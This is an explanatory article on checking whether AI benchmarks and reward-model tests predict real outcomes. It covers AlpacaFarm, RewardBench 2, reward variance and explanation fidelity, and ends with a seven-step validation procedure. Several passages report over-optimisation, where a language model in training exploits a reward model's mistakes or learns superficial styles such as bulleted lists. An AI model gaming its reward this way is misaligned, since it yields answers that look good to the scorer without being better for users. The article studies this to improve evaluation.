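A benchmark can give the same ranking every time and still measure the wrong thing. If it ranked methods by the average length of their answers, its error bars would be tiny, but the ranking would be a poor guide to which answers are better. To check what a benchmark measures, researchers compare its ranking with one from the use it is meant to represent. For a chat benchmark, the second ranking might come from human votes on real requests. For a reward-model test, it comes from the quality of the answers that developers get by using each reward model.

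Researchers usually summarise the match as a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's, the rank correlation, uses only the models' positions:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two positions. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94.

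### AlpacaFarm's simulated pipeline

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran an unusually complete version of this test. They wanted researchers to develop alignment methods cheaply with simulated annotators, then apply the best methods to human preferences, so they compared two whole pipelines. In one, language models labelled 10,000 training pairs and judged the trained models. In the other, crowdworkers did both jobs. Both pipelines compared the trained models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions from five public sets. The table gives the win rates of the models trained in both pipelines.

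| Model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (imitates best-of-N answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (imitates chosen answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in where they place the SFT models, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The paper's headline correlation is 0.98 for eleven systems, but the paper lists both win rates for only ten. The eleven systems include models that the team didn't train, from the original LLaMA 7B to GPT-4. For these models, the two pipelines differ only in the judge, and the simulated win rates range from 11% to 79%, so almost any judge would put most of them in the right order.

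The 0.94 is therefore more informative, and unlikely to be luck, since fewer than 1% of random orders of six models match that well. But only four of the six models learned from preferences. DPO, which tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, isn't among them because the team didn't evaluate it in the human pipeline. The experiment supports using AlpacaFarm to find large differences between methods, but doesn't show whether it can rank closely matched ones.

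To check the test prompts, the team also scored eleven systems on 200 instructions from real users of a public demo. The win rates on these instructions correlated strongly with those on the 805 instructions ($r^2 = 0.97$). The same simulated annotators judged both sets, so this result supports the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

### Why AlpacaFarm flips a quarter of its training labels

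In AlpacaFarm, labels from a single GPT-4 annotator led to wrong conclusions about the alignment methods, even though the annotator agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%). AlpacaFarm instead uses 13 simulated annotators, which differ in their language model or instructions, and reverses 25% of their labels at random during training.

With human training labels, win rates rose and then fell as the methods pushed the reward model's scores higher. This decline, called over-optimisation, happens because a method starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With labels from the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates did not decline, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

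The GPT-4 labels were too consistent. A single annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 10% for GPT-4 and 43% for AlpacaFarm's training annotators. Randomly flipping labels seemed to bring back the decline on its own, but the decline was strongest when the flips were combined with the 13 annotators. AlpacaFarm judged the finished models with the 13 annotators and no flips, since random flips don't change the models' expected order.

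AlpacaFarm's noisy simulator was the best one for comparing methods, but its labels were poor training data. When people judged the results, PPO trained on those labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% its starting model won. PPO won 50% when trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels and 55% when trained on human labels. A simulator's success at ranking methods is therefore no evidence that its labels are good enough to train a product.

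The validation also covered only simple, single-turn instructions, one base model and a small group of crowdworkers, who tended to prefer longer answers.

### RewardBench 2 as a guide to best-of-N and PPO

Reward-model tests need a separate check for each way of using a reward model. Malik and colleagues checked how well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling and in PPO training, and got very different results for the two.

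To test best-of-N sampling, RewardBench 2 used a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, which cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they selected. The factuality category was the best predictor. The focus and ties categories were weaker, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

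With 113 models, chance alone would leave the correlation somewhere between about 0.82 and 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger, because some of the reward models are variants that the team trained from the same base models. The 113 also range widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If a developer compares reward models whose scores are only $u$ times as spread out, a correlation of $r$ shrinks to roughly

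$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With half the spread, 0.87 becomes 0.66. A developer choosing among a few good reward models should expect something closer to the lower figure.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results of nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a DPO model trained on similar preferences scored 60.3. PPO roughly matched DPO with every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The benchmark could therefore identify poor reward models, but a difference of almost 19 points among the decent ones hardly affected the PPO results. The team reported the best checkpoint across several settings, which may have hidden some differences between the reward models.

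The sharp drop in PPO results for mismatched models occurred even when the models were closely related. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their fine-tuning, yet reward models built on the Instruct version often scored highly on RewardBench 2 but gave poor results when used to train Tulu. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also lowered PPO results, though less. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own language model, using the data and settings of a top reward model, instead of downloading the finished one.

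Across the 17 reward models, scores on five reward-model benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.89 to 0.98, yet none predicted PPO results well. Agreement with an established benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new one is valid. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better Arena-Hard results. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the language model's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

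### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Accuracy measures only how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, but training also depends on which pairs the model gets wrong and how far apart it scores the answers.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the effect of errors in a setting where they knew the true scores. They made ten versions of a reward model by reversing different shares of its training labels. Each version took a turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies. To see how much damage an imperfect copy did, they calculated

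$$\text{share of the gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true score, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model optimised for the imperfect copy and $\pi^*$ is the model optimised for the truth. If the true score starts at 1.0, reaches 3.0 with the true reward model and reaches 2.2 with a copy, the copy keeps 60% of the gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. These figures use 90 pairings but only ten reward models. Wen and colleagues also averaged 1/rank for the model trained with the most accurate copy. This average would be 1 if that model always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, and for PPO it was 0.52. Subject scores were even less reliable. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results.

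If a reward model's errors were pure random noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the damage. Suppose the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. When an answer scores above average, the share of that lead that is real is then

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the lead is real, at 75% it is half, and at 90% it is about 90%.

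Real reward models didn't follow this curve. Wen and colleagues found that, among copies with similar accuracy, the true score under best-of-N levelled off for some as N grew and fell for others. This is probably because many errors are systematic. A reward model that overrates one unusual style may misjudge only a few test pairs, but training can make the language model use that style in every answer.

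Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67. When Wen and colleagues held labelling costs equal, extra answers brought no clear benefit for PPO.

Even a reward model that makes no errors can be a poor trainer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers that the language model usually writes. Suppose the language model is equally likely to write answers A, B and C, and A is truly the best and C the worst:

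| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Less accurate but spread out | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 of 3 | 0.096 |

PPO reinforces answers that score above average, but the flat reward model scores all three close to average, so each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The variances in the table differ by a factor of about 1,400, which makes this minimum time about 11 times longer for the flat reward model. Multiplying all its scores by 50 would fix this example, but rescaling wouldn't help if the large gaps were all between answers that the language model almost never writes.

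In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of six others. They trained five of these normally and made the sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the variance of a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the language model's improvement in true score, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

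The experiment used only six reward models, and one of them was built to demonstrate the point. Among the other five, variance rose with accuracy on the language model's own answers, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but without a matching rise in the true scores. The best reward model also depended on which language model the team was training.

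A reward model's accuracy matters more in longer training, when the language model has more time to exploit the reward model's errors. It also matters more for best-of-N, where only the order of the answers counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results much better than PPO results.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This weighted accuracy usually predicts the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

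### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some reward models write an explanation before choosing an answer, and a benchmark can check that explanation as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer contains a bulleted list. A language model trained on such judgments may learn to write lists instead of becoming more sympathetic.

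Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, Qwen gave faulty explanations for 40% of its correct verdicts, and RRM for 59%. They then trained a language model with each one using PPO. Rewards rose in both runs, but the language model's test results kept improving with Qwen and got much worse with RRM.

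The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which a reward model gets both the verdict and the reason right. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the reward models' explanations against them. On HelpSteer3, plain accuracy correlated with training results at 0.366, and fidelity at 0.947.

The published scores suggest that these correlations rest on seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the contrast. Recalculating them for the other six gives a much smaller gap:

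| Test pairs | Accuracy, all | Fidelity, all | Accuracy, without RRM | Fidelity, without RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still ahead on all three, so checking the reasons looks promising. But the six remaining reward models are three versions of each of two Qwen models, and Lai and colleagues trained two of the six to improve their explanations. A convincing test would need more reward models from other developers.

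### How many models a correlation rests on

Personalized RewardBench shows that a correlation from a few models can prove little. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark, then used each one for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small language model. A larger model checked the answers against each asker's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

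If the benchmark ranking were unrelated to the results, six models would still show a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33% of the time and at least 0.37 about 25% of the time. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs per subject and has a margin of error of about three points. That many pairs makes each model's accuracy precise, but the correlation is still based on only six models.

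The paper also reports scores of 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure that gives extra weight to the top of a ranking. With the paper's formula, random orders of six models average 0.70, and any order with the right model in first place scores at least 0.90. The high scores therefore mostly reflect that the benchmark put the right model first, which a random guess would do one time in six.

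The individual results are also puzzling. The least accurate reward model, at about 54%, came second in both uses. PPO with the second most accurate reward model raised the language model's score from 0.15 to 0.36 in one subject, but lowered it from about 0.13 to below 0.05 in the other two. Ma and colleagues used no drift penalty, so some of these runs may have failed.

The next table gives rough 95% intervals for the correlations. The calculation treats the models as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow, and the approximation is crude with six or seven models.

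| Study | Prediction | Models | Correlation | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Human pipeline, all systems | 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Human pipeline, trained models | 6 | 0.94 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Lai and colleagues | PPO, from accuracy | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | PPO, from fidelity | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
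| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The results of Ma and colleagues are compatible with a useless benchmark and with a very good one.

### Validating a new benchmark

A designer can test a new benchmark in seven steps before anyone relies on its rankings.

1. **Define the use and how to measure success.** For a customer-service assistant, success might be customers' votes between answers. Choosing a reward model for best-of-N is a different use and needs its own validation.

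2. **Choose models like the ones the benchmark will rank.** For alignment methods, this means one starting model and many methods, including some that are close in quality. It takes about 16 methods to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.5. Deliberately bad models are useful for finding bugs but inflate the correlation, so the designer should leave them out of it.

3. **Freeze the benchmark and record its ranking.** This covers the prompts, judge, category weights and scoring rule. A designer who adjusts them after seeing the real results can produce a good match that won't hold for new methods.

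4. **Measure the real results separately.** This requires new prompts and human judges. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, labelling 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000 and judging one model cost $242, so 16 methods would cost about $6,900 with one training run each and $14,600 with three. Repeated runs also show how high the correlation could be. If the results of two sets of runs correlate at 0.64, even a perfect benchmark would correlate with a single set at only about $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$. Human approval can have the same faults in training and in testing, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns, so the designer should also measure something like the rate of factual errors.

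5. **Test how fragile the correlation is.** The designer should report its interval and recalculate it without each model in turn, which would have exposed the influence of RRM-32B. A simple predictor, such as average answer length, makes a useful baseline. If it predicts the results equally well, the benchmark adds nothing.

6. **Calculate the cost of trusting the benchmark.** If its top method wins 54% of human comparisons and the best method wins 55%, a developer loses little by following the benchmark, even if the correlation is mediocre. If its top method wins only 46%, a high correlation across the other methods is little comfort.

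7. **Predict the results of later methods.** When new methods appear, the designer should publish the benchmark's ranking of them before measuring the real results. This tests whether the benchmark still works after developers have started optimising for it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench matched those on RewardBench 2 less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to the original. If the predictions start to fail, the benchmark needs new prompts or a new judge, and then a new validation.
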